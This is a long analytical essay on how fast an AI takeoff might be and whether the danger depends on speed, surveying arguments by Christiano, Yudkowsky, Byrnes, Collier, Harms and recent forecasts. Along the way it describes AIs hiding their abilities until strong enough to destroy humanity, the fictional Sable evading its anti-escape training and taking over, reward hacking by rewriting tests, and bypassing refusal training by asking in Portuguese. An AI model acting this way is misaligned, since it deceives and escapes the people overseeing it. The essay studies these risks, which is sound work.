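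The wider historical record favours Christiano but doesn't settle the matter. AI Impacts, which published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, found that large jumps in ongoing technological trends are rare. It treats separately the jump from nothing to a first working version, which happens once for every measure that starts at zero. Yudkowsky's examples of the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first atomic bomb are largely of this kind. In a study for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo searched economic history for a doubling of world output with no slower doubling before it. The start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one, but the records are sparse. The 300 years after 1300 fail to qualify only because an earlier doubling had finished by 1200.

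Much therefore depends on whether self-improvement still has to start from zero. Alexander reads Christiano as saying that the loop had already started with Codex, an early AI coding assistant. Tadepalli notes that AI companies have since reported that their own systems speed up their research. These reports make a sudden start from zero less plausible, though they don't rule out a later threshold.

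Yudkowsky also argued that weaker systems could exist without changing the world much, because regulators might keep them out of use or the systems might conceal what they can do. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to look harmless for a year. The takeoff then lasts at least a year but seems sudden to outsiders.

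Christiano conceded one exception to his view. If people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day started, he thought a hard takeoff was very likely. In the model above, T would have been shrinking for years before anyone started.

### Waiting for experiments

In an argument he describes as partly hypothetical, Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil whether computer chips would still take 18 months to double their transistor density if minds that think a million times as fast as people took over the work. Doubling took about 18 months at the time, so a proportional speedup would cut it to about 47 seconds. Alexander repeats the example but adds that other inputs would dominate at that speed.

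How much physical delays dominate depends on what share of the 18 months people spend waiting rather than thinking. If 10% goes on physical processes that nobody can hurry, such as making and testing chips, the next generation takes at least 55 days however fast the designers think. The minimum falls to five and a half days if the share is 1%, and to 13 hours if it is 0.1%. Better designers could reduce the waiting by choosing their experiments well or simulating some of them, but *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* predicts that most such simulations will be far too demanding for any computer.

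This is a strong argument against a takeoff in hours, but it does little to rule out one over months. A project that spends a tenth of its time waiting could still go through six generations of chips in a year, compared with one every 18 months now. Software development involves less waiting, but large AI systems need training runs, which also take time.

Deployment takes longer still. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses the view of economists and others who see AI as a normal technology. They expect people to do a lot of research and development to fit AI into each new use, such as a particular kind of industrial design. Many AI researchers reply that AI will eventually do this work itself. Even then, AI could easily take years to transform an economy, because hospitals, factories and regulators have their own procedures.

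Yudkowsky accepted much of this in 2021, when he observed that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time was bureaucratic. But he concluded that economic statistics would show little until an AI became powerful enough to act without anyone's permission, and that everything would then change at once. Slow deployment therefore makes it unlikely that the economy will change overnight. It is little evidence of how fast machines are improving inside a laboratory, and it could even hide their progress.

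### A different kind of AI

Several of these objections assume that AI will keep needing enormous computers and large teams. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doesn't expect it to. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He expects researchers to discover a simpler and far more powerful kind of learning algorithm, like the one he believes the human cortex uses, probably within 5 to 25 years.

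Byrnes expects that once such an AI does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress built on LLMs, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years, and a hundred could do it in under four months if they divided the work perfectly. Doing a million person-years of research in one year would take the equivalent of a million researchers, so forecasts based on LLMs rely on AI to do the research.

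In terms of Bostrom's ratio, those forecasts combine high recalcitrance with a huge rise in optimization power. Byrnes expects low recalcitrance, so he expects a short takeoff even without recursive self-improvement. He puts it at up to two years, counting from when the new kind of AI still seems irrelevant. At the short end, a system could produce its first impressive results and reach superintelligence in a single training run, perhaps within the same week. He guesses that training to adult human level would take a couple of weeks on hardware comparable to one gaming graphics card.

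Byrnes gives several reasons why evidence from LLMs doesn't settle the question. Different algorithms already improve at different rates as they get more computing power, so a curve measured on one need not apply to another. LLMs also learn mostly by imitating human text, which quickly gives them much of what people know but makes it unclear how they would go far beyond it. An AI that had to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games, would struggle for a long time to become useful, but Byrnes thinks that whatever brought it to human level would then take it further with little extra work. In a July 2026 note, he adds that the long series of gradual improvements in LLM algorithms, to the extent that it is real, comes from their dependence on data and computing power.

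This answers Christiano on his own terms, because a system that nobody can use has no valuable predecessors. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, though he mentions Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as exceptions. He can't think of a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he asks believers in a smooth takeoff to name one.

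Byrnes is right that measurements of LLMs may not carry over to the AI he expects, but that leaves no measurements for that AI at all, and he admits that his figure of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess. The human brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that the last stage of finding one will be short, and he points out that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't yet produced one. The comparison with AlphaZero has the same weakness as the earlier Go example, because a company or a laboratory isn't a game that a computer can play against itself. Still, anyone who rules out a takeoff of months because of what LLMs need is assuming that superintelligence will be built on LLMs.

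Even Byrnes's shortest case lasts about as long as a training run. The table sets out how far each objection reaches.

| Objection | Takeoff in hours | Takeoff in months | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms and many parts contribute (Hanson) | Unlikely for a single project | Hardly affected | Very fast growth spread over the whole economy |
| Intelligence depends on its surroundings (Chollet) | Unlikely where learning needs outside observations | Depends on how long each observation takes | Fast gains in work that a computer can simulate or check |
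| Discoveries become harder | Impossible if this outweighs the gains in ability | The same | Any duration if it doesn't |
| Research needs hardware and trial and error (*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*) | Very unlikely if the AI already uses most of the available hardware | Hardly affected | Months of work by AI and people; a faster takeoff if hardware is plentiful |
| Weaker systems come first (Christiano) | Very unlikely if progress is smooth | Unlikely while AI improves at a yearly pace | One or two years; a jump past a threshold or after long restraint |
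| Experiments and training runs take time | Very unlikely unless waiting is about a thousandth of the work | Hardly affected | Weeks or months |
| Factories and deployment take time | Rules out overnight effects on the economy | Makes large economic effects unlikely | A rapid rise in ability inside a laboratory |

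## Does the danger depend on a fast takeoff?

Most objections to an overnight takeoff still allow one that takes months or years, which is reassuring only if the danger comes from the speed. Yudkowsky had already said that his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. The question came up again in 2025, when he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to build an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, and that a misaligned one would kill everyone.

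### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim about speed

The book says little about takeoff. In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier counts two sentences on it in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares are more explicit in the book's online supplement. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they write that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow". Their best guess is that machine intelligence has thresholds, but they write that their arguments don't hinge on it.

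Part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, whose developers leave it to think "for sixteen hours overnight". That night, Sable works out how to acquire new skills by changing its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and how to get around its training against escape, but it then needs months to take over the world. Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, points out that nothing like an intelligence explosion happens until Sable already controls the planet. Harms is an alignment researcher at MIRI, so he is defending his colleagues, but they confirm in the supplement that they deliberately kept Sable not far beyond human ability.

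Bostrom's takeoff ends when one system is more capable than the whole of human civilisation, but Sable wins before it gets that far. If an AI can win that early, people could lose control partway through a takeoff that lasts for decades, and the length of the whole takeoff would be a poor measure of the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist on a single winner either. They write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed. Harms thinks Yudkowsky still expects one system to pull ahead, but the book's argument doesn't require it.

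### Collier's objection

Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but she thinks the book's conclusion needs a fast takeoff, which she calls a "key plank" of earlier versions of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Engineers usually solve hard problems by learning from their mistakes, so they are far more likely to fail if they get only one attempt. Collier says the one-shot claim depends on today's AIs being so different from a superintelligence that people can't learn anything about it by studying them. She argues that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is also "relatively fast".

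Those last two words show that her objection is mainly about discontinuity, not speed. Her definition of a fast takeoff, rapid and sharp progress from subhuman to superhuman ability, includes both, but her argument uses only the discontinuity. She would presumably be less worried by a smooth two-year takeoff than by a ten-year one that ended in a sudden jump.

Her evidence is also about how smooth progress has been. AI has improved along fairly predictable curves, and it has spent years in the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which Yudkowsky once expected it to cross in almost no time. This counts against his record as a forecaster of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence against the one-shot claim, because AI that improves smoothly can still reach a point where people can no longer stop it.

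Harms replied to an earlier version of the review, in which Collier called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". He found that the first four points in a summary of the book don't mention speed: superintelligence is possible, its mind would be alien, training can't reliably make it nice, and nearly any such AI would want power. Only the claim about having one chance might depend on speed, and he thinks it doesn't. He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers detect late. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they still get only one attempt to deflect it. Similarly, he argues, weaker AIs let people practise on related and probably easier problems but don't give them a second attempt at the real one.

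In the comments, Collier accepted that her wording about the intelligence explosion had been inaccurate, but she still thought the argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She claimed only that gradual progress might keep people safe, which she said was enough to undermine a book that presents disaster as inevitable. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove disaster is certain.

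They therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Another review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, is sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if somebody builds a superintelligence "with techniques like those available today", but objects when Yudkowsky and Soares drop that qualification. A slower takeoff makes the qualification more important, because researchers would have longer to replace today's techniques, possibly with the help of AI.

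### Whether there is a critical try

In an exchange under Harms's reply, one commenter argued that without a sudden, local jump, no company would have to get a particular system right the first time. Companies would release imperfect systems, see how they failed and fix the next version, as they did after "Sydney", a Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. The commenter compared AI to genetically enhanced people. Each generation might be cleverer and healthier than the last and hold more of the senior jobs, but there would be no moment when somebody created "the superhuman".

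Another commenter answered that the claim about one chance concerns a "sufficiently critical try", meaning an attempt to align an AI so powerful that people lose control of the world if they fail. The try is critical because of that loss of control, whatever the AI's level of intelligence.

The case for gradual correction then runs as follows:

1. AI improves in small steps, and no single step gives a system the power to take over.
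2. When a system is faulty, people notice and contain the fault before it does irreversible harm.
3. What they learn from the fault still applies to the next system.
4. Therefore no system has to be right the first time.

The case for a critical try is:

1. If development continues, AI will eventually be so powerful that people could not stop it if it were misaligned.
2. Some system will be the first of which this is true.
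3. People can't correct a failure of that system, because they have lost control.
4. Everything they have learned comes from systems they could still stop, which may differ from it in important ways.
5. Therefore they must get that system right the first time, with methods they have never tested on anything as powerful.

Neither argument contains a duration. Either could apply to a takeoff of one month or of fifty years.

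Small steps alone don't decide between them. If a river rises by a centimetre a day, it still comes over the flood wall on some particular day. Gradualists answer that human control is divided among companies, governments, courts and armies, so AI would acquire it piece by piece. Collier makes a similar point when she calls taking over the world "a two-place function". Whether an AI can do it depends on the world as well as on the AI, so there is no particular IQ at which it becomes possible. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs exceed human experts but still can't take over, partly because biological weapons and factories would require slow experiments.

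She is right that with better defences, an AI would need more ability. But the defences would have to keep pace with AI indefinitely to prevent a critical try. People can also lose control permanently without any single dramatic release. One commenter suggested that the point of no return might come long before an obvious takeover, and gave the stock market as an example. AI had supported little of the market's value five years earlier, but by 2025 other commenters on the same page were citing that value as a cost of banning AI development.

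The disagreement is therefore about whether people will keep noticing and containing failures as AI becomes more powerful. If they do, a critical try never arrives, and the commenter who introduced the term accepted that someone who expects adequate checks and balances can reject the argument for this reason. The commenter also accepted a second reason, that earlier AIs might do so much good research that people could reasonably hope to get the critical system right the first time. But if containment fails at some stage, nobody will be able to correct the failure, and it makes little difference whether it comes from one system or from a hundred working together.

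Suppose companies make twenty major releases, and the first has a 50% chance of being seriously misaligned. The table shows how containment affects the chance that at least one misaligned release escapes. In the middle column, the chance of misalignment stays at 50% for every release. In the last column, lessons from each release make the next one a fifth less likely to be misaligned.

| Chance of containing a misaligned release | Uncontained failure if lessons don't carry over | Uncontained failure if they do |
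|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 64% | 22% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 74% |

A single critical try with the same 50% chance of misalignment would fail half the time. Twenty correctable releases are much safer if people contain almost every fault, but more dangerous if they contain only half, because each release is another chance to fail. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats releases as independent, though a blind spot shared by all the companies could defeat containment every time. The calculation also leaves out the speed of the takeoff, which would affect how often containment works and how much people can learn between releases.

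### Whether the failures stay visible

AI companies already rely on the gradualist premises. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive at a discontinuous moment, and withheld the language model GPT-2 partly as practice for it. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog applies the same idea before release. If researchers see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, undo part of the training and retry until the model appears well aligned. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change the plan or explain why the problem seems intractable.

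Both approaches work only if misalignment produces signs. So far it often has, and developers have made behaviour like Sydney's very rare. They have been less successful with reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests its code must pass. One commenter under Harms's reply noted that companies had known about this fault in several models and still could not fix it in time for release. Collier thought they could have fixed it if they had made it a priority. Even if she is right, releasing a model with a known fault because of other priorities is not a good sign for correcting misalignment release by release.

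Yudkowsky and Soares expect later failures to be less informative. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they compare AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire's probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. But when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. They also write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no unmistakable warning while AIs are still weak enough to be harmless.

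Their comparison with Apollo is about understanding, so more time helps only if researchers use it to understand more. Still, a slow takeoff would give them more systems to study, and in the wide range Collier describes between expert ability and world domination, an AI could overestimate itself, try to take over and fail. Harms grants that such a failure might be useful, but he worries that an AI too weak to take over has no use for plans to do so and may never form any. The first AI to seriously scheme against its developers could then be the first one able to succeed, after ten years of honest predecessors. He considers this possible but does not predict it.

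Safeguards can also stop working when an AI's way of thinking changes. In the book, Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, and over the sixteen hours its concepts drift away from human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the safeguards to an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. It may work in English and Spanish but will miss someone who starts to think about electricity and air pressure. They also give the real example of early chatbots, which companies trained in English to refuse requests for drug recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

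Collier took Sable's new way of thinking as evidence that the story depends on a discontinuity. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the three technical advances behind Sable are no bigger than the changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A further comment suggested that Collier's point partly holds, because in the story the same sudden change improves Sable's ability and breaks the tools for overseeing it. But an update could break those tools without making the AI more capable. In the comment's example, a humourless overseer can supervise an earnest model until the model learns sarcasm, a change that might not show up on a chart of capabilities.

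People also have to act on the failures they see. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the COVID pandemic, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak remained a possible cause. This one bad response shows that more time and a visible warning are not enough, though it doesn't show that governments would ignore an AI disaster.

### Losing control slowly

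Even a takeoff without a jump might leave one project in charge. Kokotajlo's 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run ten to a hundred times as fast, with many projects competing. He argued that one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate the others, because a lead of any given length contains more progress when progress is faster. If a thirty-year lead would have let a country defeat its rivals during the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be enough at ten times the pace, and a lead of less than four months would be enough at a hundred times the pace. If the leading project's AI were misaligned, the AI could hold the advantage instead of the project.

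This argument has a weakness, which is that leads may shrink as progress accelerates. If everyone does research ten times as fast, rivals may also copy or rediscover an invention ten times as fast. A lead that would have lasted three years then lasts less than four months, and the leader's technology is no further ahead than before. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore requires progress to accelerate more than copying does. That could happen if the leader kept its work secret or its rivals lacked the computers to run what they stole.

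*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, also drops the assumption of a winning project, and its argument doesn't require any AI to seize power or even want it. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, the need disappears. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then find it harder to make the government regulate those companies. Anyone who keeps people in jobs that AI does better loses out to competitors, so each replacement can be sensible even if together they leave people permanently without influence.

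The gradualist commenter described a similar future, in which successive waves of AI gradually take more control. The commenter thought people could correct mistakes along the way, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep enough power to do so.

The most serious objection is that AIs aligned with their users would help them resist disempowerment. People could ask how their influence was changing and use AI to organise, negotiate and vote in their own interests. If the AIs refused, that would be the familiar alignment problem, and if a few owners used them against everyone else, it would be a concentration of power. Thomas Larsen similarly complains that the term "gradual disempowerment" combines several different threats, some of which don't make sense to him. But good advice doesn't remove the pressure of competition. Two countries may both understand that an arms race harms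 them and still be unable to stop it. The argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest as a claim about this kind of collective failure, and a longer takeoff would give it more time to develop.

### What a takeoff of years would change

A slower takeoff most weakens the arguments that assume nobody has time to respond, or that one project finishes its takeoff before any rival starts. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* treats a sudden foom as improbable but still the most obviously dangerous case, because it seems to lead to "one critical try" with no chance to learn. If takeoff takes years, a critical try is still possible, but the case for it needs a separate argument that containment will fail. Confidence that disaster is inevitable also becomes harder to justify, since it requires confidence that every alignment technique people and AIs might develop in those years would fail.

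Some arguments require a fast takeoff, but not an overnight one. Forethought, for instance, worries that institutions may be too slow to settle questions such as the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. A three-year takeoff would still be far too fast for them to do so, though one lasting several decades might not be.

A slow takeoff wouldn't undermine the claims that training won't reliably produce the intended goals and that an AI with other goals would have reasons to seek power. Lessons from weak AIs could also still fail to apply to strong ones. More time gives researchers a better chance of solving these problems, but how much better depends on what kind of AI training produces. In a later post, Harms imagined that training naturally produces AIs that are nearly "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction from people. He doesn't believe this, but he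 thought that if it were true, slow and careful iteration could make them fully corrigible. If training instead produced AIs that hid their faults, extra years of testing would help much less.

Harms nevertheless favours policies that slow AI down, as do others who take the danger seriously. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed in July 2026 that the world delay superintelligence until 2040 to allow time to prepare.

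## How long researchers now expect a takeoff to last

Most of the objections to an overnight takeoff don't rule out one that lasts a year or two, and most recent forecasts predict a takeoff of about that length. But some forecasts measure the time until a machine becomes superintelligent, while others measure the time until AI progress reaches a certain pace, whatever the machines can do by then.

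### Forecasts since 2024

The 2013 survey by Müller and Bostrom, on which Urban based his guess, pointed to a wait of years or decades between human-level AI and superintelligence. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much shorter wait in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could automate AI research and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He counted that decade as a gain of at least a hundred-thousandfold, or a little over threefold a year, which is about what other researchers estimate for recent years. His forecast depends on whether a vastly larger research force would make progress ten times as fast.

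The takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, is about as short. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explains why in a passage reproduced on a wiki page about it. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with help from many AIs but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. These gains compound, and when the team worked through the consequences, it got a "one-year-or-so takeoff to superintelligence".

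The team did not treat this as its central expectation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander answers "sort of no" when he asks whether they really thought things would move so fast. He and several others on the team expected automation to progress more slowly, and he suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, another team member, said they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Such a scenario needs definite dates even if its writers are unsure of them.

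The group has since moved its dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the full automation of coding and superintelligence as separate milestones. It put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These changes mostly concern when a takeoff would begin, not how long it would last.

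The most prominent estimate of 2026 comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that, if nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of AI fully automating AI research. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

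The table also includes Byrnes's forecast, which assumes a different kind of AI, and a broader one from Forethought about technology in general.

| Forecast | Start | End | Duration | Method | Bostrom's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Survey of experts | Moderate or slow |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Human-level AIs automate AI research | A decade of progress in algorithms | A year or less | Extrapolation | Moderate |
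| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Many AIs help with AI research | Superintelligence | About a year | Scenario, with questions to researchers | Moderate |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI can accelerate research | A century of technological progress | A few years | Analysis of faster research | Moderate |
| *Foom & Doom 1*, 2025 | A new kind of AI still seems irrelevant | Superintelligence | Up to two years | Personal judgement | Moderate, or fast at the short end |
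| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI research is fully automated | Progress ten times as fast as now | About 1.5 years | Model with historical data | Moderate |

Bostrom's own clock stops later than most of these, so some of the takeoffs in the table could be longer by his measure.

The agreement on a year or two is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasts are not independent. Tom Davidson of Forethought is one of the 22 authors, and most of the forecasts since 2024 assume that AI takes over AI research and its gains then compound. If that assumption is wrong, all the forecasts that rely on it are wrong too.

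They are also conditional on such a takeoff happening at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2025 pilot study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Participants estimated the chance that "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Clark was more confident in May 2026, when he gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

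### How fast AI improves now

Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, training efficiency doubled about every nine months. At ten times that pace, it would double in less than four weeks.

Most estimates of efficiency gains for newer models are somewhat higher, at around threefold a year, and one is as high as tenfold. Developers have also increased the computing power used to train their models four- to fivefold each year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, this makes effective compute grow 12- to 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. In a software-only takeoff, without growth in computing power, software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast as it does now just to keep overall progress at its present rate.

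The length of the tasks that AI can do has grown at a similar pace. Chan and colleagues write that in AI research, the best systems could only do tasks of a few seconds in 2023 and can now do tasks that take experts hours to days. If that means going from thirty seconds in mid-2023 to eight hours in mid-2026, the length doubled every three to four months. Doubling task length doesn't mean doubling intelligence, and it can't be compared directly with doubling efficiency. But AI is already improving very quickly on any of these measures. Chan and colleagues describe its progress over the last few years as largely steady, so an intelligence explosion would be a break from the recent trend.

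### The returns parameter

Better software is the most likely cause of such a break, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas making better chips usually means waiting years for factories. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that if AI fully automated AI research, software progress could plausibly keep getting faster even if the amount of hardware then stayed constant.

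More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the software again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

Against this, discoveries get harder to find as research goes on. The returns parameter, *r*, measures which effect is stronger. In its simplest form, it is the number of times the efficiency of software doubles when the total amount of research doubles:

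software efficiency ∝ (total research)^r

Progress accelerates without added hardware only if *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research more than doubles software efficiency. The table shows one case on each side of that threshold. Both cases assume that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Total research | Software if r = 2 | Months to next doubling of research | Software if r = ½ | Months to next doubling of research |
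|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 34 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.75 | 4 | 48 |

When *r* is 2, the first doubling of research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but with four times the workforce it takes half as long. The intervals add up to two years, or to one year if the workforce grows continuously instead of at each doubling. When *r* is ½, the workforce grows by only 40% while the work doubles, so each interval is longer than the last, and total research takes more than seven years to reach 16 times its starting amount. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year.

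Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. All of these are above the threshold, though the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

An *r* above 1 means that progress will accelerate, but not how soon. That also depends on how fast software is improving when the AIs take over. In the continuous version of the model, progress reaches ten times its starting pace after

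0.9 / [g × (1 − 1/r)] years

where *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement at the start. The table applies this to the range that Ho and Whitfill found, with two of the published estimates of how fast software improves now.

| Yearly improvement at the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 10 months |

The published figure of a year and a half is near the fast end of this range. All four times would be shorter if replacing thousands of people with millions of AIs made progress jump on the first day.

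If *r* stayed constant, a curve that reached ten times its starting pace after 18 months would go to infinity two months later. Software can't improve without limit, so *r* must eventually fall, and the distance to the limit determines how much happens in those last weeks. The simulation in Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes such a limit, estimated mainly by asking people how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its authors called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that it would be fair to want a much wider range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

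### When computing power is scarce

An AI researcher has to test its ideas, and the tests need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments and other training. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers have to share the machines that a few thousand people used before.

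The need for experiments can reduce the effect of *r*. Suppose that research depends equally on researchers and experiments, and grows with the square root of each. Four times as many researchers running the same number of experiments then do only twice as much research, so an *r* of 1.5 has the effect of 0.75. Progress keeps accelerating only if *r* multiplied by the researchers' share, which is one half in this example, is above 1. That share must be above about 53% if *r* is 1.9, and above about 83% if it is 1.2. If every new idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers add nothing.

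However, better software reduces the compute that experiments need. Forethought notes that improvements in algorithms have done this in the past, for training runs as well as experiments. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments each time efficiency doubles, the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers, and *r* keeps its full value.

So the outcome depends on whether experiments can stay small. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they must. Small experiments may not show what works in a huge model, but researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and more research might improve these extrapolations. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing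 power, but their results were inconclusive.

Some algorithms may also be useful only with more computing power than anyone has. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme equation, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If both are 100, capability is 10,000. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until T increases. Consistent with this, past progress seems to have favoured large models. But developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they kept getting more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

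The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold during an 18-month takeoff but hardly at all during a takeoff of a week. Scarce computing power is therefore a much better argument against a takeoff of days than against one of a year or two.

Training time similarly limits how short a takeoff can be. A large training run can take three months or more. At ten times the present pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now, so a new model would be badly out of date before its training finished. Developers could shorten the runs or keep improving one model after its main training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

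### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI progress with no growth in computing power or human labour. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. The 22 authors use a looser definition, which requires only that years of progress fit into months. A burst of progress that ran at ten times the normal pace and then levelled off could meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

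They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They take the return to research to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Progress then keeps accelerating on its own if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research productivity, a threshold of about 15% per point.

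To estimate the actual figure, they compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model was current, no conclusive evidence showed that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study had found that it slowed them down. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated in a company survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

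The fourfold estimate comes from the company's own employees, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

However, 9% is an average, and the authors think the rate has been rising. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the latest rate would be about 19% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate the authors list, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would already exceed. If they improve only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. The calculation is too rough to show whether AI research has passed the threshold, but the authors' best guess is that it hasn't. Chan and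 colleagues also think that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

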